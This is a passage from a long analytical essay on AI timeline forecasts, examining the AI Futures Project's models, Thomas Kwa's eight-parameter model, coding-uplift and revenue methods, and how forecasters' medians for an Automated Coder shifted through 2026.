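Even if the first three steps were now certain, the other seven would keep the total at 10%. A reader who found recent AI progress overwhelming would therefore have to stay sceptical, unless that progress also made robots and chip factories easier to build. AI that can do research might well have that effect, but a chain of ten probabilities can include it only as an unstated adjustment to the later ones.

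### A model with a feedback loop

The AI 2027 team put this kind of feedback at the centre of its next model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers only AI's effect on AI research, leaving out robots and chip-making. It has three stages, with the same loop running through all of them:

1. The leading company's training compute, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, gives its effective compute.
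2. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do and how good its research judgement is.
3. Human coders, AI coders and the computing power set aside for experiments determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. The number of experiments, multiplied by how well the company chooses and interprets them, gives its research effort.
5. Research effort makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again.

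The forecasters supply the future growth of computing power and human staff themselves. Thomas Kwa of METR, the lead author of its original paper on time horizons, summarised the equations in a comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The last step of the loop is

rate of change of S = S^(1 − β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, software that is ten times as efficient takes ten times as much effort to improve by the same percentage. If β is 0.5, it takes about three times as much.

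In the model, a gain in coding leads to a much smaller gain in research speed. The forecasters' median estimate for early 2026 was that AI tools were as useful as having 1.8 times as many software engineers. The model takes roughly the square root of this, 1.34, because doubling a team does not double its speed. Limited computing power for experiments reduces the gain further, and with Lifland's settings, research is only 1.1 times as fast.

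The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The team later described it as AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers. To estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, the forecasters plot METR's time horizons against effective compute and extend the curve to the horizon they think an AC would have. The model uses time horizons only for this estimate. Because the curve is plotted against effective compute instead of dates, the AC arrives later if spending on computing slows.

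In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, which means the second makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company gains little until AI overtakes its better ones. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes the human researchers unnecessary.

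The third stage covers what happens when AI does all the research. One milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although the forecasters call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Progress may speed up even without more chips. Suppose a tenfold gain in software efficiency improves AI's taste enough to multiply research effort by 10^m. The next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research, so it takes 10^(β − m) times as long. If β is 1 and m is 1.2, each tenfold gain takes about 0.63 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating. If m is 0.8, each takes about 1.6 times as long, so progress slows. With Lifland's settings, progress keeps accelerating in 38% of the simulations, but not in the median one.

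### Data and judgement among the 33 inputs

The model has 33 parameters. Its announcement warns that only some of their values are based on data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Lifland described in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and in replies to readers how he had set several of the important parameters.

| Input | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Growth in computing power and staff | Past growth, with a judgement about when it will slow |
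| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's data, though Lifland chose 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend |
| How much easier each doubling gets | Lifland's intuition, with some weight on fitting the past |
| Time horizon an AC needs | Judgement: 125 years for Lifland, less for Kokotajlo |
| How fast improvements get harder to find (β) | The history of AI progress since the early 2010s |
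| Gap in taste between the best and the median researcher | Mostly surveys |
| How fast AI's taste improves | How quickly AI passed through the range of human ability in other fields |

Even the inputs based on data require judgement. AI's progress from mediocre to excellent at other skills has been measured, but the team had to assume that research taste will improve in the same way. One survey it used to check its assumptions about taste had 12 respondents. Another input, the speed of research with unlimited coders, has a 90% range of 2 to 201 times the current speed.

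The date of the AC is most sensitive to the three time-horizon inputs in the table, and these interact. Starting from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, reaching 125 working years takes about 19 doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes 5.5 months and growth in computing and staff stays steady. The 19 doublings then take almost nine years if they never get easier, and four years if each takes 10% less time than the last. The forecast is also four years if doublings never get easier but an AC needs a horizon of only one working month. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date while disagreeing about how AI will improve and what coding requires.

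A physicist commenting on the model's announcement held roughly the second view. They expected steady exponential growth, but thought a one-month horizon at 80% reliability might already be enough for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project called this reasonable and noted that the model could represent it. Kokotajlo had also noticed that the shape of the curve and the horizon required were linked. Changing only the shape moved his AC date from 2029 to 2034, but he doubted that he should leave his other inputs unchanged, because a horizon of a given length would then mean something different. A reader who moves one slider on the model's website may therefore need to adjust others by hand, as may someone who edits one of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten probabilities.

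Another commenter thought the argument from an infinite time horizon did not belong in this calculation. The argument concerns how METR's measure relates to ability, and the measure could rise sharply without AI becoming able to replace coders any sooner. Lifland replied that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that an AI could replace coders. His reply is persuasive if the required horizon was chosen with the accelerating curve in mind. If it was chosen separately, the objection holds and the forecast comes out too early.

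### Five years later, mostly without new evidence

The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the April 2025 model's. The team broke down the largest shift, which moved the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 under the median settings.

| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Early AI speeds up research less, and research gets harder | 2 years |
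| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as coders | 1 year |
| New data on 80% time horizons | 0.6 years |
| Other revised estimates, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 years |

About an eighth of the change came from new measurements of AI, and the rest from rethinking how research works and what its inputs would be. Correcting the programming error that titotal had exposed accounted for part of the largest item, but most of that item came from better assumptions, such as allowing for diminishing returns.

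Even the 0.6-year figure depended on the team's choice to compare the old forecast only with 80% horizons, which had grown more slowly than the team had expected. The team acknowledged that its calculation ignored the good performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%.

A delay of this kind means that the first model's forecast was less certain than it looked, not that AI progress slowed in 2025. The new model gave only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date, so the two sets of simulations barely agreed, even though largely the same people had built both within nine months. Simulations vary the inputs but keep the same equations, so their range leaves out the possibility that the equations are wrong. Lifland used his judgement to allow for this. His settings gave a median of late 2030 for the AC, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown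 mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

The calculation seems to have changed the forecasters' minds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past medians for artificial general intelligence, which they define as TED-AI. Lifland's moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the old model, and to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the new one. Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Several newspapers reported a bigger change because they compared the old most likely year with the new median. Kokotajlo felt that the AC could not be more than five years away, but wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says rather than my intuitions".

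The model would have served no purpose if Kokotajlo had overruled it whenever it disagreed with him, though one reader asked why anybody should trust a forecaster with so little confidence in his own thoughts. The forecast's weakness is that he chose many of the inputs himself, then moved the model's answer back by a year after weighing a long list of considerations without numbers. New evidence soon pointed the other way, and by April 2026 his median for the AC was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

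### The same question with eight parameters

Kwa found the 33-parameter model hard to understand and spent about 15 hours building a smaller one, which he published in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters and does without time horizons and research taste. Its two equations are

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

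f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and S and β have the same meaning as before. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour if AI does half of all tasks, and a hundred times as much if AI does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in labour makes research only 2.5 times as productive. In this model, growth in computing power contributes more to research than automation does.

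The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which this share is 50%, and σ is the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores. The parameter v sets how quickly the share rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute, and each further step of the same size in log-odds takes the same factor. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so some tasks always need people in this model.

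Kwa ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value from a range. The median date for automating 99% of AI research was in 2032. In most runs, AI companies were producing 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035.

A much cruder calculation gives nearly the same date. Kwa assumed that software was becoming five times as efficient each year at the start of 2026 and that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Together these multiply effective compute by 13 a year. Keep that rate constant, ignore the feedback loop, and start in January 2026 with AI doing 37.5% of the work, the middle of Kwa's range. The date then depends on v alone:

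| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed for 99% automation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (Kwa's lowest value) | 2,100-fold | December 2028 |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | 2.1 million-fold | September 2031 |
| 4.2 (Kwa's highest value) | 2.1 billion-fold | May 2034 |

The middle row is about a year earlier than the full model's median. In his own tests, Kwa also found that v and β had the largest effects and the other parameters had only modest ones. He called the ranges educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see which guess matters most, but the forecast still depends on that guess.

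The resemblance between his date and the AI Futures Project's is weak confirmation, because his assumptions about future computing power approximate the larger model's and he talked to its authors about their choices. He argued that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it. But his own analysis gives later dates when 1/v is above 3.6, and his range for 1/v extends to 4.2. He later agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model's output.

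His criticism of the larger model was more telling. By changing only how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, he could move the date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. The range is wide partly because computing power and staff grow more slowly in the model's later years, so if the AC doesn't arrive while growth is fast, it arrives much later. The doubling parameter is also among those with the least data. Kwa doubts that a three-year horizon has a clear meaning, since it is uncertain how much help from a manager such a long project would include.

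He suggested instead using data on how much AI speeds up researchers. Suppose AI did at most 20% of research work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The ratio of AI work to human work would have risen at least 2.4-fold, and if it kept rising at that rate, AI would do 99% of the work by late 2031. Evidence of such a steep rise would count strongly against 2049. But both percentages are guesses about work inside AI companies, and Lifland doubted that they could narrow the range much until somebody measured them properly.

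### When smaller pieces help

Forecasters can use past technologies to partly test whether modeling the inputs separately improves a forecast. A commenter on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pointed out that progress in computer chips had followed a straight line over time more closely than it had followed investment. Another commenter cited a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, which compared two rules for predicting the cost of 62 technologies. One rule assumed that costs fall steadily over time, and the other that they fall with each doubling of cumulative production. The production rule did only slightly better, because production usually grew exponentially over time.

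This suggests that splitting a trend into its inputs adds little while the inputs keep growing steadily. It should help when their growth is about to change. AI companies cannot keep multiplying their spending and research staff at recent rates for long, which is a good reason to model each separately in a forecast for the 2030s. For a forecast one year ahead, METR's trend line may be just as accurate.

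Splitting is also more useful when each piece can be checked before the final date. A forecaster can compare the assumed growth in computing power with the chips that companies buy next year. The error in Cotra's biological anchors report came to light this way, once data on algorithmic progress had accumulated. But nobody can check the time horizon an AC needs until an AC exists. If an added piece has no data, the forecaster has replaced one judgement about the date with several about less familiar quantities, and may trust the result more because of the arithmetic.

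One reader of the December announcement wanted the forecasters to put their names to smaller milestones, and asked whether the model was untestable until an AC arrived or 2031 ended. Kokotajlo had described some nearer-term evidence that would change his forecast. He thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, and said continued fast growth would move him towards earlier dates. By November 2026, METR's time horizons showed no such slowdown. Kokotajlo also said he would treat a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for an earlier date, and a doubling or less as evidence for a later one.

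Kokotajlo thought the best trend to extend would be coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the model needs, and a forecaster could extend it until AI multiplied every engineer's output by ten or a hundred. But measuring it means comparing people who use AI with people who don't, and METR has struggled to find programmers willing to give up their AI tools. Lifland told AXRP that other benchmarks were having problems too, because it had become so difficult to write hard enough tasks. The team nevertheless added uplift and revenue to its forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

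## Combining three methods and an earlier scenario's errors in August 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published a forecast that relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. They updated it in April 2026 by putting new measurements into the same model, and again in August by adding two other ways to estimate the date.

The April update moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three years to one, "due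 to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

Lifland's reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog allows a rough breakdown of the shift. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with 4.5 would delay his AC from June to October 2028. If each half-month has the same effect, going from 5.5 months to 4 brought the date forward by about a year. Raising the required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125, or seven doublings, would add another 14 months. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one was only 1.6 doublings, so it probably brought the date forward by three to six months. Together, the two changes account for most of the shift.

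The shorter doubling time seems the better supported of the two, but part of the reduction may come from METR's new tasks. In Costa's comparison of seven systems, one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 5.5 months would then become 4.6 months, close to Lifland's new figure, with no change in AI progress. A target 12 doublings away would also become more than 14 doublings away. Seven systems are too few to support such a long extrapolation, but if the conversion holds, the required horizon should have risen when the suite changed.

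### Evidence or impression?

A new model can be a good reason to change the required horizon, which depends on a belief about how METR's tasks relate to real software work. If an AI with a given horizon is more useful at work than expected, a shorter horizon may be enough to replace engineers. But the update doesn't describe what Opus 4.6 did that Kokotajlo had not expected. The model's test results had already helped shorten his estimate of the doubling time, so he may have counted some of its success twice. Lifland also knew about the model but left his requirement at 125 years.

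A reader of the AI Futures Project's update inferred that its forecasts had "high-ish sensitivity" to how generally impressive new models were, and one of the forecasters replied that this was basically correct. So the change was based on an impression with some evidence behind it. Someone who follows coding agents closely may well notice a real improvement before any benchmark shows it. But Kokotajlo has had no feedback on how long a horizon is enough for an AC, and nothing in the update explains why the new figure should be one year rather than two years or six months.

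Other evidence in April was easier to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue in early February, nine months after its release. In December, Kokotajlo had named continued fast growth in benchmarks and revenue as reasons to expect an AC sooner. So he had given the direction of the April change in advance, but not its size.

### Extending coding uplift

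The main weakness of the time-horizon method is that nobody knows what horizon an AC needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added one method based on coding uplift and another based on AI revenue. Each method estimates how capable AI must be to count as an AC, and the model calculates when the leading company will reach that level. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead each chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results in a mixture. All three gave uplift the most weight.

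The uplift method extends the gain above 1x, because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. To see why this gain might grow exponentially, suppose AI does a share f of the coding instantly and engineers do the rest. They then finish 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so

uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

This is the ratio of the work AI does to the work people do. An uplift of 2x means AI does half the coding, and 20x means it does 95%. If the ratio doubles at regular intervals, AI's share follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as in Kwa's small model.

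Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

The choice of target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Using the full model's median uplift at the AC, which is 32x, instead of 20x adds less than four months. Plausible requirements for the time horizon range from one working month to 125 years, which is more than ten doublings.

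A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that uplift multiplies human work, so it produces nothing when there is no human work to multiply. If AI does 95% of the coding and nobody remains to do the other 5%, the project stops. Someone replied that AI is doing a growing share of the work, so uplift shows how close it is to doing all of it. This is reasonable if the last few tasks are similar to the earlier ones. The full model assumes that AI's share eventually reaches 100%, but in the simple formula it never does, so 20x is still a guess about when the remaining tasks stop mattering.

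### How fast are engineers now?

The method is very sensitive to the current uplift. If the uplift is only 1.04x, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, and the AC is 44 months away. If the uplift is 4x, the AC is 13 months away. Kokotajlo used both uplift figures as evidence, the first from an experiment by METR and the second from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

METR (2026) paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI (an uplift of 1.22x) for the ten developers who had also been in the first study, and 4% less (1.04x) for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include 1x, or no speed-up,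 and the interval for the returning developers runs from about 0.92x to 1.61x.

METR thinks the true figures are probably higher. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks. One didn't submit work that took two hours with AI and 20 without, because it would be too painful if METR assigned it to be done without AI.

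Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most could greatly lower the measured uplift. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Together the ten tasks take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, an uplift of 1.8x. If the developer leaves out the two long tasks, the measured uplift is 1x. METR believes that only a minority of tasks and developers are missing, so the actual bias may be smaller than in this example. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

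Even if the 1.04x is accurate, it is the wrong starting value for a forecast made in August 2026, because the developers were using tools from months earlier. If 1.04x was right for November 2025, the method's doubling time implies 1.14x by August and an AC nine months sooner. The formula would have given no date in early 2025, because AI had slowed the developers down and there was no gain to double.

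Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. A separate survey of 18 people covered a capability much closer to an AC, and the results were far less dramatic. Only one person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it even odds of being able to after three more months of work on its supporting software.

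Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that the 4x is hard to interpret. An employee might mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. But some of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it easy, in which case losing AI would hurt the company much less than a fourfold slowdown would. Greenblatt's own guess was about 1.55x across all staff, based on how much faster people would have to work to make up for losing AI. He thought well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he came to believe the true figure was 4x, his median for the AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

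### A trend made from unlike surveys

Kokotajlo's doubling time also came largely from Anthropic's surveys. The reported uplift rose from 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos was above the long-run trend on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The forecasters corrected for this by using the date when the trend would have reached Mythos's capability, about a year after Sonnet 4.5, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months.

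Kokotajlo argued that employees probably exaggerate, but that this would affect the growth rate only if they had started to exaggerate more. But the surveys may have changed in other ways. The 1.25x was a median from people chosen for being among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x was a geometric mean from technical staff. A survey of 16 people about Opus 4.6 came between the two. A commenter on the Redwood Research post noted that their estimates ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, with an arithmetic mean of 152%, or 2.52x. An arithmetic mean is always higher than a geometric mean when answers vary. A trend drawn through the three figures therefore mixes changes in AI with changes in who was surveyed and which average was used.

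Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt's judgement. This choice made his forecast later. With the corrected survey doubling time of 3.5 months, an uplift of 2x would have put the AC in November 2027.

The current uplift can affect the date both directly and through the growth rate it implies. The last two columns below use the growth rate since late September 2025, assuming the 1.25x uplift for that date is accurate.

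| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to 20x if the gain doubles every 5 months | Doubling time since September 2025 | Months to 20x at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | None: uplift has fallen | Never |
| 1.7x | 24 | 7.1 months | 34 |
| 2x | 21 | 5.3 months | 23 |
| 4x | 13 | 3.0 months | 8 |

The 1.7x is Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research work as a whole, and Kokotajlo took it into account when he settled on 2x. With a fixed doubling time, the difference between 1.7x and 2x hardly affects the date, but if the difference also changes the growth rate, it moves the date by almost a year. Kokotajlo's 2x and five months are consistent with each other, but they largely depend on the same surveys, so one mistaken survey could make both wrong.

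### Revenue as a measure of capability

The third method estimates how the leading AI company's annualised revenue grows with capability. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon, so they used a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then had to guess the leading company's revenue when it first had an AC.

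Suppose the company earns $50 billion a year now and would earn $1 trillion a year with an AC. If revenue grows fivefold each year, the AC is 22 months away. If the right threshold is $300 billion, it is 13 months away, and if it is $3 trillion, 30 months. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but the threshold is less certain. One reader of the August post pointed out that a company can sell much more of its existing AI without getting much closer to replacing its engineers. Another noted that competition could hold revenue down while capabilities rose.

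### When three methods agree

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give.

Agreement is good evidence if the methods' errors are independent. Suppose k estimates each have a standard deviation of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ. Adding up the variances and covariances gives their average a variance of

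[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The table applies this to three methods. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between two estimates, σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which indicates how far apart they would usually be.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average of three | With unlimited methods | Usual gap between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58σ | 0 | 1.41σ |
| 0.5 | 0.82σ | 0.71σ | 1.00σ |
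| 0.8 | 0.93σ | 0.89σ | 0.63σ |

If each method's error has a standard deviation of 18 months, averaging three methods with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to about 17 months, and adding more equally correlated methods would never bring it below 16. Agreement can mislead because methods with strongly correlated errors usually give similar dates, as the last column shows. Three similar dates are therefore also evidence that the methods share their errors.

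All three methods use the same projection of how quickly AI will become more capable, so if growth in computing power slows unexpectedly, all three dates will be too early. They also use the same model equations, and Kokotajlo chose the inputs for each. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, but 0.8 seems closer to the truth than zero.

Averaging three identical probability distributions gives the same distribution, so agreement between the methods does not by itself narrow the combined forecast. Kokotajlo narrowed his by judgement. His final forecast put the 10th percentile in January 2027 and the 90th in April 2030, a range of 39 months. For the uplift method alone, a reader found a range of 54 months on the project's website, from November 2026 to May 2031. If all three methods had ranges that wide, narrowing the forecast this much would require the correlation between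 their errors to be only about 0.3. The other two methods may have had narrower ranges, though.

The authors warned in a footnote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the inputs. They had tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before choosing his own uplift inputs. A forecaster can also guess roughly where a set of inputs will lead without calculating it. In April, Lifland had described a "pure vibes-level difference" between himself and Kokotajlo, who felt that progress in coding agents pointed to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. His intuition may have been right, or it may have influenced all three sets of inputs.

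The three forecasters disagreed with one another more than Kokotajlo's three methods did.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median for the AC | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They used the same model, methods and published evidence, but their medians span 26 months. A better test would have a different person choose each method's inputs, without knowing the dates the others had reached.

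### Grading the world against a scenario

Kokotajlo also used the AI 2027 scenario, which contains many predictions with dates. If progress is slower than the scenario predicted, a forecaster can delay the remaining events in proportion. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added a note raising this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

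In the scenario, which starts in April 2025, coding is automated 21 months later, at the start of 2027. Dividing those 21 months by the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario gives a new interval, which is added to April 2025 to get a new date.

| Pace compared with AI 2027 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

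Kokotajlo used 75% and moved his median one month earlier. He saw the result as agreeing with the other three methods, but the grade partly measures the same things they do. It includes METR's time horizons, the uplift from AI and the leading company's revenue, so it would probably agree with the three methods even if they were all wrong.

The February report had also corrected for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start of the scenario's final phase from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August calculation left out this correction. With a similar delay, the date at 75% would have fallen in early 2028, and Kokotajlo would have had no reason to bring his median forward.

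The grade depends on how the forecasters average the predictions. Grouping them into categories such as compute, revenue and benchmarks gave 58% to 66% in February. Averaging them individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which the authors thought less important than measures of capability. That is a good reason to group them, but using the 84% median would have brought the forecast date for the AC forward by more than seven months.

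Some individual grades are just as flexible. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model where the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule, but at 66% of the pace of the mistaken curve that most readers had seen on the website.

Uplift had one of the lowest grades, with a pace of 17%, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of past uplift. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its finding that AI slowed developers down. Suppose they had thought uplift was 1.10x in April 2025 and would reach 1.20x by December, but now think it rose from 1.02x to 1.12x. The increase is as large as they predicted, but measured from their original starting point of 1.10x, uplift has risen only a fifth as much as predicted. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo said that uplift had risen about as fast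 as they expected but was lower throughout.

### Choosing which predictions count

An outside reader had graded the scenario earlier, and the argument that followed shows that the same error can look small or large depending on how graders measure it. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". A commenter pointed out that August was only about four months after publication, so a one-month delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than predicted. At that rate, a prediction for two years out would come true several months late.

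Another commenter objected to the choice of tests. The scenario had forecast a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, while the review's 62% was for a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% on the original and 36% on the revision, but OpenAI's Operator had scored lower on the revision, at 31% compared with 38%. It was therefore unclear whether the revision was easier or harder, and treating the two tests as equivalent was a judgement that could make progress look faster or slower.

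The AI Futures Project made similar choices in August. It removed the scenario's benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its compute predictions for late 2025 because they were old. It also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because there was too little data.

The old predictions that the authors dropped included one of the clearest misses. The scenario had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The authors graded this prediction in February using an actual score of 74.5%, so they knew how it had turned out when they later removed it. There is a case for dropping old predictions, since they are weaker evidence about the current pace. But part of the increase from 65% may come from that choice, and part from new data. If the authors had set a rule in February for when predictions expire, the two effects could have been separated.

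The authors kept some of the results that looked bad, including their largest error, which was about how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. They kept it even though they thought the survey might have been a poor measure. They also said that the section called "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026, had mostly not come true.

Accurate early predictions do not show that the later parts of the scenario are right, because people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about when AI will automate research. Stretching the scenario's whole timeline by a third assumes that it is right about how AI will automate coding and wrong only about the speed.

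### Allowing for mistakes nobody has found

Lifland used earlier errors to correct his own model. He was glad he had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than the AI 2027 timelines model did. In August he again set his forecast later than the new model's, but by a smaller margin because he and others had tested that model more thoroughly.

This is a sensible use of a track record, but the record covers only one model. No superhuman coder exists yet, so we can't check whether 2030 was a better forecast than 2028. Lifland judged that 2030 "looks more right" mainly by comparing it with his later views. The April update then moved his AC date about a year and a half earlier, which suggests that unknown errors could make a forecast either too early or too late.

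Halstead made a similar adjustment and gave the probabilities. His model put the chance of an AC at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. These figures seemed too confident to him, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to giving the model 80% of the weight and giving the other 20% to a view in which the chance of an AC is only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Writing the correction this way lets another forecaster dispute it, for example by accepting that the model could be wrong but asking why the alternative should be so slow.

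### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project's record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence starts in 2018. Some of the early dates are reconstructions, such as Kokotajlo's median of 2070, which is based on the 30% chance he gave for 2040 or earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
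| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, according to a reader who had looked up the figures, so his dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier in 2026. These changes make it unlikely that he was only finding new arguments for a fixed opinion, though they could have followed the mood around him as well as the evidence.

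The recorded reasons for these changes vary in quality. In July 2022 Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He later moved it to 2038, but wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, and guessed that GPT-4 and Cotra's revised timelines had contributed. He thought the next change, to 2035, came at least partly from spending time around people who expected AI sooner. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited the argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work, but added that it probably convinced him because a slowdown in one kind of training had already shaped his intuitions.

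The dates also refer to different things. Over the years Kokotajlo forecast human-machine parity, a "point of no return" and the automation of remote jobs before settling on TED-AI. In August the team announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied the opposite. Readers comparing the August dates with earlier ones cannot tell how much of the change comes from this clarification.

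## The November 2026 report on Anthropic and the forecasts it changed

The August forecast relied heavily on surveys that Anthropic had chosen to publish. On 5 November, METR, an outside group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reported on data the company had not made public. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Five days later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027.

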